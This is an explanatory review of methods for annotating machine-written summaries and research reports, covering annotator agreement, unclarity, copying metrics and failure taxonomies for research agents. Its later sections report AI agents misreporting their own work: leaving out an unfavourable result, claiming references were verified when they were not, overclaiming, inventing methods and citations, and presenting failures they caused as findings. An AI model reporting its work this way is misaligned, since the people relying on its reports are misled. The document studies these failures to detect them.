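Three of the LAMP writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one made about 50% more edits than either of the others. The passages they changed overlapped by an average of 0.57 out of 1, or 0.23 when the edit category also had to match. Two of the writers called the phrase "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and the third called it redundant exposition, and both labels are reasonable.

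The study of "slop", a popular word for generic, low-quality machine text, had a similar outcome. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, language technology and philosophy to define it, and reduced the answers to seven categories. Two are close to unclarity. "Density" covers text with many words and little information, and their guide's example includes the phrase "various factors and elements". "Coherence" covers text that is poorly organised or hard to follow.

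Three professional copy-editors each judged whether 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries were slop, then marked the problem passages in each text. They agreed on the overall judgments about as often as expected by chance (Cohen's kappa between −0.12 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement). However, between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked.

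Agreement on the categories depends on the statistic used. Density scored 0.55 and coherence 0.51 on Gwet's AC1, which Shaib and colleagues prefer because the editors used the labels at very different rates, but the scores were 0.17 and 0.11 on kappa. One editor marked about 13 passages per news article and the others about 6 and 4, so that editor's lower threshold for annoyance probably explains part of the disagreement.

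Narrower questions and more training seem to help. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, had four graduate students judge 175 machine summaries of meetings for eight types of error:

- missing information
- redundancy
- wrong references, such as crediting a remark to the wrong person
- incorrect reasoning
- hallucination
- incoherence, meaning disjointed logic within or between sentences
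- linguistic inaccuracy, which includes ambiguous terms
- structural disorganisation, meaning events in the wrong order

The students answered one yes-or-no question per error type and gave a reason each time. Their handbook illustrated every definition with a mild and a serious example, and they spent 43 minutes on each summary. Their agreement was about 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha. It is easier to agree on whether a summary contains an error than on which words are at fault, so this doesn't mean that the students would have matched the copy-editors' overlap.

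Kirstein and colleagues identified linguistic inaccuracy as a category during annotation, because earlier work had not clearly defined it. These errors were more common in the more fluent models. LED, an older summarisation model, made them in 3 of 35 summaries and GPT-3.5 in 9, mostly by using terms that were ambiguous in context. Incoherence fell from 13 summaries with LED to 9 with GPT-3.5. Both models are now obsolete, but ambiguous terms are easy to miss in fluent sentences, and annotators should expect more of them as grammar improves.

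### Whether unclarity is only taste

A sceptic could take the low figures as proof that unclarity is a matter of taste. An annotator who marks "various factors" may simply prefer a different kind of prose, and training a model to avoid such marks would then teach it one person's preferences.

For BooookScore, Chang and colleagues showed each marked passage and the annotator's question about it to a proofreader who had not annotated that book, and asked whether the passage was confusing. The proofreaders confirmed 79.7% of the marks. This is much higher than the agreement on whether a text is slop, probably because they knew from the question what to look for. The question might also have led them to doubt passages they would otherwise have found clear, so 79.7% may be too high. Only one person annotated each summary, so we don't know how many confusing passages the annotators missed.

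The marks also measured something other than which summaries the annotators preferred. In the merged summaries, 89.4% of sentences had no marked errors, against 82.1% in the running ones. But when the same proofreaders compared pairs of summaries, they preferred the merged version by only 54% to 44%, because the running version had more detail and some of them cared more about that.

Neither result shows that unclear passages harm readers. To show that, an evaluator would need to test what readers understood. In the ideal experiment, the evaluator would take summaries with marked passages, repair only those passages, and randomly give intended readers the original or the repaired version. The readers would then answer questions that the source answers, such as "At which hospital was the classifier less accurate?" If those with the repaired version answered more questions correctly, the marked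 passages would have hindered understanding. If they didn't, the result would support the sceptic.

Several studies use parts of this design. *Translating Legalese* (2023) had participants read either an expert-written summary of a Supreme Court opinion or a simple AI-generated summary, and judged the summaries by their effect on readers rather than by measures of the text.

In ReLay, 50 laypeople each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then three that a model had tailored to questions they asked in a chat. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them higher. But the expert-written summaries always came first, so practice could have contributed, and the chat may have taught participants something before they read the summary. Nobody marked unclear passages, so the gain can't be traced to clearer wording.

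Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Guo and colleagues in which readers understood human-written plain-language summaries better than model-written ones, but rated the two about the same. This suggests that people may not notice when they have failed to understand a text, so an annotator's sense that a passage is clear is weak evidence that others will understand it.

Readability formulas avoid personal judgment but measure something else. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a text requires:

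grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Various factors may affect performance" has 5 words and 11 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.3. The repaired sentence, "Different scanners may explain the lower accuracy at hospital B", has 10 words and 20 syllables, which gives nearly the same grade, 11.9. "Some things may change how well it works" is vaguer than either but scores below zero, which corresponds to a reading level below kindergarten.

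The scores are still useful for comparing vocabulary and sentence length. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that language models' very short summaries of research papers scored as harder to read than human-written ones on seven formulas, and harder than the original abstracts. Text labelled "plain language" is not always easier to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) used language models to score ten collections of summaries, and some of those meant for the general public were rated about as readable as those meant for experts.

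Until someone runs the full experiment, an evaluator can run a small version of it to check the marks. Two or three people who fit the description of the reader see only the summary and answer the question that the annotator wrote. If they cannot answer, or give different answers, the annotator keeps the mark. If they all give the answer that the source supports, the annotator withdraws it. For "Various factors may affect performance", the question is which factors and in which direction. If every reader answers that different scanners may lower accuracy, the next sentence has explained the vague one, and the annotator should relabel the vague sentence as overlength.

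## Marking text copied from the source

A program can find copied words more reliably than a reader can, but it can't determine whether copying them was a fault, because that depends on the task. Before anyone starts counting, the guidelines therefore need to define when reusing the source's wording is a fault.

### When a copy is an error

Copying is an error when the task calls for something else, such as condensing a text or explaining it in simpler words, because the reader gains little from the source's own sentences. A long copied passage also needs quotation marks, because without them readers take the wording, and any opinion in it, to be the summariser's own. The invented summary of the classifier note opens with "We trained a classifier", which is correct if the research team publishes the summary. If a hospital's press office publishes it, "we" wrongly implies that the press office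 did the work.

A copied sentence can also stop making sense once its neighbours are gone, like the one about "the drop" in the invented summary.

Definitions, legal wording and figures should usually stay as they are, since a small change can alter what they mean. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a patent that shortened "Radio Interface Based Synchronization" to "RIBS", which an older model, LongT5, turned into "bribs coordination". Accurate quotations in quotation marks are also fine, provided that they don't crowd out the summary. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that copied passages also serve as their own evidence, because a reader can find them in the source.

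Copying needs its own category because checks for accuracy don't reveal it. The guidelines of Min and colleagues, for instance, allow any wording that preserves the source's meaning, so a copied sentence and a good paraphrase get the same label.

### Measures of copying

Most measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The simplest is:

share of new n-grams = (n-grams in the summary that the source does not contain) / (all n-grams in the summary)

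Another is the longest copied run, the number of words in the longest unbroken sequence that appears in both texts.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news summaries, introduced two measures that take every copied piece into account. Their procedure starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run beginning there that also occurs in the source. That run becomes a fragment, and the search resumes after it. If no run begins there, the word counts as new and the search moves on by one word. Then:

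coverage = (sum of the fragment lengths) / (words in the summary)

density = (sum of the squared fragment lengths) / (words in the summary)

In their example, a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 7/10 = 0.7 and a density of (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5. If the seven words had come from seven different places, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7. Coverage reflects how much of the wording comes from the source, and density also reflects how long the copied pieces are.

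The table shows all four measures for the invented summary and for the repaired version from the discussion of unclarity: "We trained a classifier on 12,000 scans. It reached 91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B. Different scanners may explain the gap." The counts ignore punctuation and capitalization, and no run crosses the end of a sentence.

| Measure | Invented summary | Repaired summary |
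|---|---|---|
| New three-word runs | 13/23 = 57% | 6/18 = 33% |
| Longest copied run | 7 words | 9 words |
| Coverage | 20/33 = 61% | 20/24 = 83% |
| Density | 106/33 = 3.2 | 136/24 = 5.7 |

The repaired summary is better, but it copies more on every measure. All 13 new runs in the invented summary come from the sentences with the false 91%, the "various factors" and the empty closing remark. Nonsense therefore lowers measured copying just as a good paraphrase does.

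A threshold on the length of the longest copied run does no better. The invented summary contains two copied runs of seven words, "We trained a classifier on 12,000 scans" and "The drop may come from different scanners", so any threshold flags both or neither. Most annotators would accept the first if "we" is right, because it shortens a ten-word sentence and reports a figure. The second is a complete sentence that no longer fits its surroundings. In the repaired summary, the nine-word run is "91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B", which nobody should reword. A threshold of eight words would therefore flag these correct figures and miss the misplaced sentence.

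A threshold is still useful for deciding what annotators look at. A program can highlight every run of, say, five or more words that also appears in the source, and the annotator then decides what repair the passage needs. The passage is a copying error if it needs quotation marks, condensing or different wording to do what the task asked, but not if the only possible repair is to swap words for the sake of it.

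Exact matching also misses lightly edited copies. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, show a fifteen-word sentence in which a model changed only "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that". The longest copied run is five words, and 6 of the 13 three-word runs count as new. Their measure, MINT, therefore includes the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In this example, it covers 13 of the 15 words. To calculate MINT, they take the harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down strongly, of this share and the shares of copied runs of one to four words, and subtract it from 1. A high MINT means a lot of rewording.

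### How much people and models copy

Review articles sometimes carry a short summary under an important reference. For *Not too long do read*, researchers collected 35,626 of these summaries and had five open-weight models summarise the abstracts of the same papers, using the length of each human summary as a guide.

| Writer | New single words | New word pairs | New three-word runs | Average length in words |
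|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 46.1% | 86.3% | 95.1% | 25 |
| Llama 4 | 39.9% | 81.6% | 92.7% | 43 |
| gpt-oss | 39.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% | 62 |
| Qwen3 | 37.7% | 80.7% | 92.9% | 153 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.4% | 77.1% | 90.2% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 73.8% | 87.9% | 60 |

The models copied between 7% and 12% of their three-word runs, and the researchers copied 5%. Part of the gap may be because the models saw only the abstract, while the researchers may have read the whole paper, and any term they took from its later pages would count as new. The models are also no longer current, and the comparison left out the commercial models.

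A human baseline can also be too easy to beat. *Synthesizing Scientific Summaries* (Sharma, Paretkar and Sharma, 2024) reports that with some settings the tuned models produced a larger share of new n-grams than the human summaries, but those summaries consisted partly of sentences from the papers' abstracts.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, build the comparison with a human reference into the measure itself:

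abstraction ratio = (1 − overlap of the summary)³ / (1 − overlap of the reference)³

Overlap is the share of words, or of word pairs, that also occur in the source. A ratio of 1 means the model reworded as much as the person did. Cubing magnifies differences between texts that copy nearly everything, so a summary with 95% overlap scores about 16 times as high as one with 98%. The tests covered four older models on 50 articles from each of two news collections. BART copied about 97% of its words in both collections, although the human summaries in one overlapped with their sources by only 61%.

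Katwe and colleagues also treat a ratio above 2, measured on word pairs, as a sign of high hallucination risk. This threshold flagged 22 of the 50 summaries that the model Pegasus wrote for one of the collections. The label is too strong, because the ratio depends only on word overlap, which can't separate paraphrase from invention. With the repaired summary of the classifier note as the reference, the invented summary has a single-word ratio of about 13, while an accurate summary that used no words from the note would have a ratio of 216.

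The patent study in *LLM-ReSum* offers some evidence on whether copying bothers readers. Three graduate students rated 180 summaries of 30 patents for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Six models wrote the summaries, the newest being GPT-3.5. Nguyen and colleagues then examined the summaries rated 2 or less out of 5. Three of the models had mostly copied long phrases or whole sentences, and one of them had joined the pieces incoherently. These three models' summaries had low clarity ratings but high scores on ROUGE, an automatic measure that rewards shared wording.

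The raters had not marked copying. The researchers identified it afterwards as the explanation for the low ratings. This is plausible, but patent sentences are already hard to read, so a copied one may get a low clarity rating because of how the lawyers wrote it.

### Why copying makes a summary look faithful

A model that copies a whole sentence from the source is unlikely to contradict it. *FEQA* (2020) reports that older models made more factual errors as their sentences moved further from the source's wording. An evaluator who counts only contradictions may therefore rank a model first because it rewords the least.

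*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to correct for this. The researchers sorted the training examples of a headline-writing task into four groups by how much the human headlines copied, and trained a copy of BART on each group. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the source supported each of 200 headlines per model. From the group that copied least to the group that copied most, coverage rose from 50% to 87% and the share of judgments that were "faithful" rose from 72% to 89%, although the researchers had done nothing to make the models more accurate.

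These four models form a control curve, which gives the faithfulness that a system should reach through copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference between a system's faithfulness and the curve its effective faithfulness. The control column in the table interpolates linearly between the two nearest of the four models.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage | Difference in points |
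|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE aim to make summaries more faithful by ignoring training examples or words that seem unreliable. Both improved on ordinary BART by three to four points, but they also copied more and ended up slightly below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues built a selector that takes four candidate headlines and picks the most reworded one that a trained checker accepts as faithful. It gained less than one point over BART but was the only system in the table to beat the control.

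Dreyer and colleagues varied copying within a single model by rewarding or penalising long copied fragments as it generated text. Crowdworkers judged 600 summaries at each of 17 settings. For a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of factual summaries fell from 91.2% to 76.7% as MINT, which increases as copying decreases, rose from 17.6% to 70.8%. Factuality also differed between models with the same MINT. At a MINT of 50%, this model's summaries were factual 84.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a model trained on the BBC summaries in the XSum collection.

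They also proposed a combined score, (2 × factuality + MINT) / 3. An older model that copied almost everything had the highest factuality, 92.5%, but its MINT was only 5.5%, so its combined score was 63.5. BART scored 66.4, with 91.2% factuality and 16.8% MINT. The weight of two is a convention, and someone who needs a dependable summary of a contract has no reason to reward rewording. Reporting accuracy and copying side by side is more informative, as is comparing the accuracy of systems that copy about equally.

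Newer tests also find that copying and faithfulness are correlated, though the evidence is limited. Long and colleagues analysed six models' answers to 839 questions. Annotators had marked every word in the answers that the supplied documents didn't support. Models with higher coverage and density had fewer such words, but with only six models, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

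They then prompted four models to copy more. One method only selected and reordered source sentences, while another had the model revise its answer in rounds, with feedback on copying, relevance and fluency. Pure reordering scored 0.3 to 2.7 points higher on automatic measures of faithfulness, but its text was less fluent for all four models, as measured by how predictable it was to another language model. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) likewise reports the highest automatic faithfulness scores for summaries made of extracted sentences. Such scores may partly measure copying itself, since Ladhak and colleagues found that three automatic faithfulness measures all rose with coverage.

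*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) makes a model slightly more likely to choose any next word that would complete a word pair from the source. Annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, one written with this change and one without. They found the summary with the change more faithful in nine pairs (18%), less faithful in four (8%), and equally faithful in the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference. They rated readability equal in all 50 pairs, so mild copying did no visible harm to readability.

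### Copying from somewhere other than the source

A model can also copy from the examples in its prompt, from its training data or from other people's published work. An annotator who compares the text only with the given source will miss this copying, because the copied material looks new.

Copying is easiest to check when the source is the prompt. In *Not too long do read*, researchers gave each model five example summaries and counted how many three-word runs from them reappeared in the model's own summaries. Llama 4 reused at least one such run in 13% of its summaries. Many of these matches are probably stock phrases, but one summary by DeepSeek-R1 consisted entirely of runs from the examples.

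Text recited from training data is harder to detect because few outsiders can search that data. One test, used in the earlier comparison of news, medical and legal summaries, is to give the model only an article's title. Any long match with the article must then have come from memory.

Plagiarism of other work may involve no copied wording. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to search for the origins of 50 machine-written research documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written on the experts' own topics, and 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to showcase their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step by step), with 4 meaning that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. For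 every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

Twelve documents, or 24%, kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check. The figure was 36% when it included cases in which the authors could not be reached. One published example reproduced an existing method for estimating a model's uncertainty but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". That change would be scored as originality if new n-grams were counted.

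Software did poorly for the same reason. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers to disguise their origin. Two language models recognised the match about 89% of the time when given both versions. When they had to find the original with a paper search engine, the rate fell to 51% for one and 69% for the other. The commercial checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 rewritten papers Gupta and Pruthi tried.

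The experts' instructions told them to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. All 50 documents were machine-written, most of them by a model that is now old, so the study can't show whether human proposals borrow less. Still, reviewers in an earlier study had read one of the plagiarised examples without noticing its origin, because their task was to rate novelty and feasibility. Evaluators who want to detect borrowed ideas have to ask for them explicitly and pay people who know the field for the time it takes to search.

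## Judging research reports and technical write-ups

The checks described so far assume that an annotator can read the whole source. This works for a four-sentence note, but an AI agent writing a deep research report may draw on dozens of web pages that it found and chose itself. When a model runs an experiment and writes the paper, the source is its code, logs and results. Product documentation has to match both the company's existing documents and the product.

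Suppose a model had trained the classifier in the invented example and written the note about it. The model wrote "We have not tested a third hospital", but a line in its log shows that it did test one, got 64% and left the result out. That line is the only proof of the contradiction, so an annotator who sees only the note will find nothing wrong.

The evaluator therefore has to collect the evidence before annotation starts: the exact task, a saved copy of every page the agent opened (web pages change), and the code, data and logs of any experiment.

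### How the four failures change

| Failure | Deep research report | Write-up of the model's own experiment | Product documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlength | A point that returns in a later chapter without adding anything | Steps and results that bear on none of the conclusions | Background that delays the user's next step |
| Contradiction | A claim that conflicts with the page it cites | A claim that conflicts with the code, logs or results | An instruction that doesn't match how the product behaves |
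| Unclarity | The reader can't tell which source a claim rests on | An expert can't tell what the model did or measured | The user can't tell what to do next |
| Verbatim copying | Sentences from a web page without quotation marks | Text from earlier papers without credit | Passages that describe another product or version |

Research tasks often set a minimum length, so a long report isn't necessarily overlength. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a task that called for at least 10,000 words on AI in schools. The agent repeated the same UNESCO and OECD guidance, slightly reworded, in its chapters on methods, results and discussion. Each passage looks reasonable in its own chapter, so annotators find this kind of padding only by comparing chapters.

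Contradictions are harder to define in research reports because sources disagree with one another. If two pages give different figures and the report correctly cites only one, the claim matches its citation, but the reader never learns that the sources disagree. This error deserves its own label, such as "unreconciled conflict", because the fix is to report both figures or explain why one was chosen.

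*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes this fault in a taxonomy with three failures for research reports. Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias means overlooking conflicts between sources or relying too much on one of them. One agent gave conflicting economic figures for an airport in Rapid City and didn't reconcile them. Synthesis hallucination means filling gaps with claims that the retrieved pages don't support. Goal drifting means straying from the question or from the format the user asked for. The researchers ran two research systems on the same 100 tasks, and GPT-5 labelled the failures.

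| Reports out of 100 | Open Deep Research, running GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, running Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 44 | 13 |
| Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias | 10 | 23 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drifting | 51 | 7 |

The systems differ in both software and model, so the table can't show which caused the gap. GPT-5 also judged the reports from a system that ran on GPT-5. Of the 33 reports with contradiction neglect, 30 also had at least one of the other failures, which a single label per report would have hidden.

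Research reports and papers usually have expert readers, so technical terms are clear enough, but missing details can still make the text unclear. For example, an expert who reads "We evaluated the classifier on held-out scans" can't tell whether the scans came from the two hospitals that supplied the training data or from a new one, which changes what the accuracy means. For documentation, the evaluator can have a user try to follow the instructions with the product.

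Copying is often correct in documentation, where commands, button labels and error messages must match the product exactly. In a paper draft, the larger worry is the use of other people's work without credit. The study of plagiarism in machine-written research documents showed that this can happen without any shared wording.

### A taxonomy from 1,000 research reports

The OPPO team built DEFT, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure, from about 1,000 reports by deep research systems. Their tasks came from an existing benchmark of 100 research questions. Seven experts rewrote the questions to specify such things as length, scope and format. The team then derived the taxonomy in three steps, following a method from the social sciences called grounded theory:

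1. **Open coding.** Five language models from different developers read the records of nine systems. For each record, a model first wrote a report on what had gone wrong. The models then gave each failure a short name and description, reusing an existing name if one fitted. The team merged names with similar meanings and dropped rare ones, which left 51 concepts.
2. **Axial coding.** The team and the models grouped the concepts into broader types over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours settling their differences and sharpening the definitions. This produced the 14 types.
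3. **Selective coding.** The team sorted the types into three groups: reasoning, retrieval and generation, meaning the writing of the report.

They then applied the types to 36 records from two systems that they had kept out of the process, and needed no new type. This shows that the list also covers other systems of that period. It may still be incomplete, because models did the first reading, and any fault they tend to overlook would be missing from every later step.

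Generation accounted for 39% of the failures, retrieval for 33% and reasoning for 28%. The next table matches the failures discussed earlier to the nearest types in DEFT.

| Failure | Nearest DEFT type | Share of all failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlength | Redundant Content Piling | 2.5% | The report on AI in schools |
| Contradiction | Information Integration Failure | 2.9% | A report claimed to cover more than 25 devices, but its specification tables listed 14 |
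| Unclarity | Deficient Analytical Rigor, in part | 4.3% | A report claimed that its model could spot financial risks in advance, without discussing how uncertain its predictions were |
| Verbatim copying | None | | |
| Unsupported statement | Strategic Content Fabrication | 19.0% | An essay gave a private investor's family fund an "audited" return of 30.2% a year, though such figures are generally not public |

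Overlength, contradiction and unclarity together make up less than a tenth of the failures recorded with DEFT, even if every case of Deficient Analytical Rigor counts as unclarity. The most common type is fabrication, followed by Insufficient External Information Acquisition (16.3%), in which the agent relies on what it already knows instead of searching. An evaluator who applied the four categories from short summaries unchanged to research reports would miss most of these failures. The share of overlength may be low partly because the tasks set a minimum of several thousand words, which makes long reports seem to follow instructions.

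Some error types describe the agent's work more than its text. Verification Mechanism Failure, for example, means the agent didn't check its sources. In one report with this error, on AI in psychotherapy, several of the 24 references led to pages that didn't exist, and others were review articles, which the task had ruled out. The report still claimed the agent had verified them all. An annotator who has only the report can mark a dead link and a false claim, but can't see whether the agent skipped the check or ran it badly. It is safer for annotators to label what is wrong on the page and for developers to work out the cause from the agent's records.

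The OPPO team scored each system with the formula

score = N × cos((errors / N) × π/2)

where N is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the first ten errors lower the score by only about one point, while going from 80 errors to 90 lowers it by 15. Since the formula can be reversed, the next table gives the error counts that the published scores imply. The last column is the share of checklist items that each system's reports satisfied. The checklists, which experts drafted and a language model refined, list three to five requirements per task.

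| System | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Generation errors | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 | 66.6% |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 | 57.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 | 51.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80 | 80 | 69 | 67.5% |

Kimi K2 understood its tasks and found material about as well as the leading systems, but wrote up the results badly. The OPPO team gives Gemini's average score as 72.89, but Gemini's three scores average 92.28, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems.

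### When the model reports its own experiment

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out a whole research project. They gave each of eight combinations of model and agent software the same 100 tasks, most based on recently published papers whose results they hid from the agents. In each of the 800 runs, the agent planned a study, searched the literature, ran code, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it. Experts read complete records of runs, including code and data, and built a taxonomy of 45 failure patterns. These cover the six stages and problems that span several stages.

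Four of the patterns belong to the writing stage:

| Pattern | How common it was | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Report–code traceability gap | 60.5% of runs | The report gave a shrunken neural network an energy use of about 596 picojoules. The results file had 1,191.4, the same as for the original network. |
| Overclaiming and selective narrative | 78.1% of runs | The report announced a 9.8-fold improvement in an object detector whose score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 out of 1. |
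| Omission of critical limitations | 62.2% of runs | The report listed five limitations but not that the study had answered a different question from the one set. |
| Methodological and citation fabrication | One of several kinds of invented evidence, which was much rarer in the strongest systems | The report described a cross-check against 44 catalogued passages. The code contained no such catalogue. |

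Only the first case is a clear contradiction, and an annotator needs the results file to see it. The second accurately compares the scores of two detectors that both fail, so checking the numbers will not expose the problem. The third is an omission. For write-ups of experiments, the list therefore needs categories for overclaiming and missing limitations, and annotators need to know the field well enough to recognise a score of 0.15 as a failure.

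The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then delivered the report without fixing it. One agent compared simple forecasting models with a neural network and reported in the abstract that the best simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In the review section, it called this finding uninterpretable because the neural network was almost certainly broken. An annotator should treat this as a self-contradiction, mark the abstract and link the mark to the review section, since many readers will stop at the abstract.

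Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of refining the definitions, so a new team would probably agree less at first. A model annotator then labelled all 800 runs. With access to all the files and a fixed set of instructions, it agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75 on individual patterns and 0.83 on four broad groups of causes. A model that saw only the transcript and answered in a single call reached 0.53 and 0.62 respectively. The two set-ups also used different instructions, so access to the files may not account for the whole gain.

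The percentages also depend on how readily the model annotator labelled faults. It labelled about 16 patterns per run on average, and an automatic check sent back any analysis it classed as too shallow, which may have raised that number. Fei and colleagues give no agreement figures for individual patterns, so a rate such as 78.1% is less certain than it looks.

### What experts notice and what they miss

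*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* shows how scientists judge answers about papers they wrote themselves. Two researchers wrote 68 questions on their own papers and commented on a model's answers. The project team, which also included a third domain expert, a language technology specialist and a researcher in human–computer interaction, sorted the comments into seven categories:

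| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answers | Wrong facts, misreadings of the paper, self-contradictions |
| Hallucinations | Invented terms, numbers, citations or page references |
| Incomplete answers | Missed main points, sections or details |
| Question interpretation | A misread question, or an answer to a different one |
| Synthesis issues | Findings credited to the wrong paper, or papers described one by one without any connection |
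| Formatting issues | Verbosity, notation errors, poor wording, inconsistent references |
| System failures | Limits of the model or the search software |

Ten other scientists then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They talked through the answers, first without a list and then with a set of questions based on the schema. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, was small and is now old, so its error counts are a poor guide to current systems, but the experts' behaviour is more likely to carry over.

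Eight of the ten experts complained of verbosity before they saw the list. They objected less to wordy sentences than to content they hadn't requested. One asked for a paper's main technical proposition, also got its justification and impact, and remarked, "I didn't ask for that". Another asked how a type of optical component is made and got an answer about its properties and uses, nearly all of which the expert found true. Under the deletion question, almost all of such an answer is overlength, and the missing explanation of how the component is made is an omission.

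Notation errors were harder to notice. Only one expert noticed one unprompted, and one more did so with the list. In one answer, the model wrote p_x where the paper has p_a(x, t). The surrounding explanation was broadly right, but the equation was wrong. The schema lists notation under formatting, which it treats as less severe than factual error, but it also gives the same swap as an example of a partly incorrect answer. To avoid this double listing, evaluators can mark the error as a contradiction if the symbol stands for a different quantity in the paper, and as unclarity if the text never defines the symbol. Either can be a major error in a technical text.

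Experts also overlooked false references, even to their own work. One of the ten spotted invented citation details without help, after seeing errors in their own name. With the list, eight did according to the results table, although the text names only five. Earlier evidence showed that a long list can lead annotators to mark errors that aren't there. That risk is smaller here because annotators can look up a page number or journal name.

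Some errors can't be tied to a single sentence. Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, about writing a textbook on training language models, reports that models can get a single sentence right, but over a whole chapter they produce confusing wording, muddled organisation and random conceptual errors that non-experts won't catch. This is one writer's experience, but it suggests that a form that only lets annotators mark spans is too narrow for long texts. Annotators should also be able to attach an error to a whole section, as the experts who judged long answers did for missing information.

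Product documentation needs a different expert, one who knows the product and its users. In *Generative AI for Technical Writing* (2025), de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen had three language models write documentation content from a product's existing documentation. A technical writer marked the errors by hand. The researchers also scored the texts for word overlap and asked a language model to judge their correctness. The writer's assessments were more closely related to the model's judgments than to word overlap. This makes sense for instructions, where replacing "enable" with "disable" changes one word and reverses the effect. But only one person marked the errors, so we can't tell whether another technical writer would have marked the same ones.

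### Error lists and rubrics

An evaluator can also judge a write-up with a rubric, a list of requirements for one particular task, and check which requirements the output meets. The research group Epoch AI used rubrics to grade models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

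Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected each of these outputs or sent it back for revision. The 65% may also come mostly from the easier requirements. A follow-up listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for employees.

One of the October tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do, although its own set-up had caused them. An annotator who checked the report against the logs could confirm the 22% figure and might pass the sentence, because the error is in the explanation. To find it, the annotator has to ask why the runs failed. Fei and colleagues call this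 pattern "artifacts as insights", and their model annotator found it in 52.4% of runs.

The invented summary of the classifier note shows how a rubric and error annotation complement each other. Suppose the rubric requires the number of scans, an accuracy for each hospital and the fact that nobody has tested the classifier at a third hospital. A hurried grader would pass the summary on the first two requirements, because it does give an accuracy for each hospital. An annotator using the four error categories would mark the false 91% but not the missing fact about the third hospital, because omission is not one of the categories.

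The same difference may explain why the OPPO team's two measures give conflicting results. Tongyi DeepResearch met the most checklist items of the five systems in the table, yet its reports also had the most errors. A report can discuss everything on a checklist even if half of its figures are invented. A grader checking for reliable evidence should catch this, but only by opening the sources.

An error list is better than a rubric when readers will rely on individual statements, as in a medical or legal report, or when a developer wants to know what to fix. It also works across tasks, since a contradiction is the same kind of error in any report. Rubrics take new work for every task and cover only what their writers thought of.

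A rubric is better than an error count for deciding whether to hand a task over to a model. A text with no errors may still be useless, and an error count doesn't set a standard for acceptable work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Rubrics also suit faults of judgment that can't be marked in a single span of text. On a harder graphic, Fable 5.1 included too much information to communicate well, while a designer at Epoch made a simple chart from the same brief.

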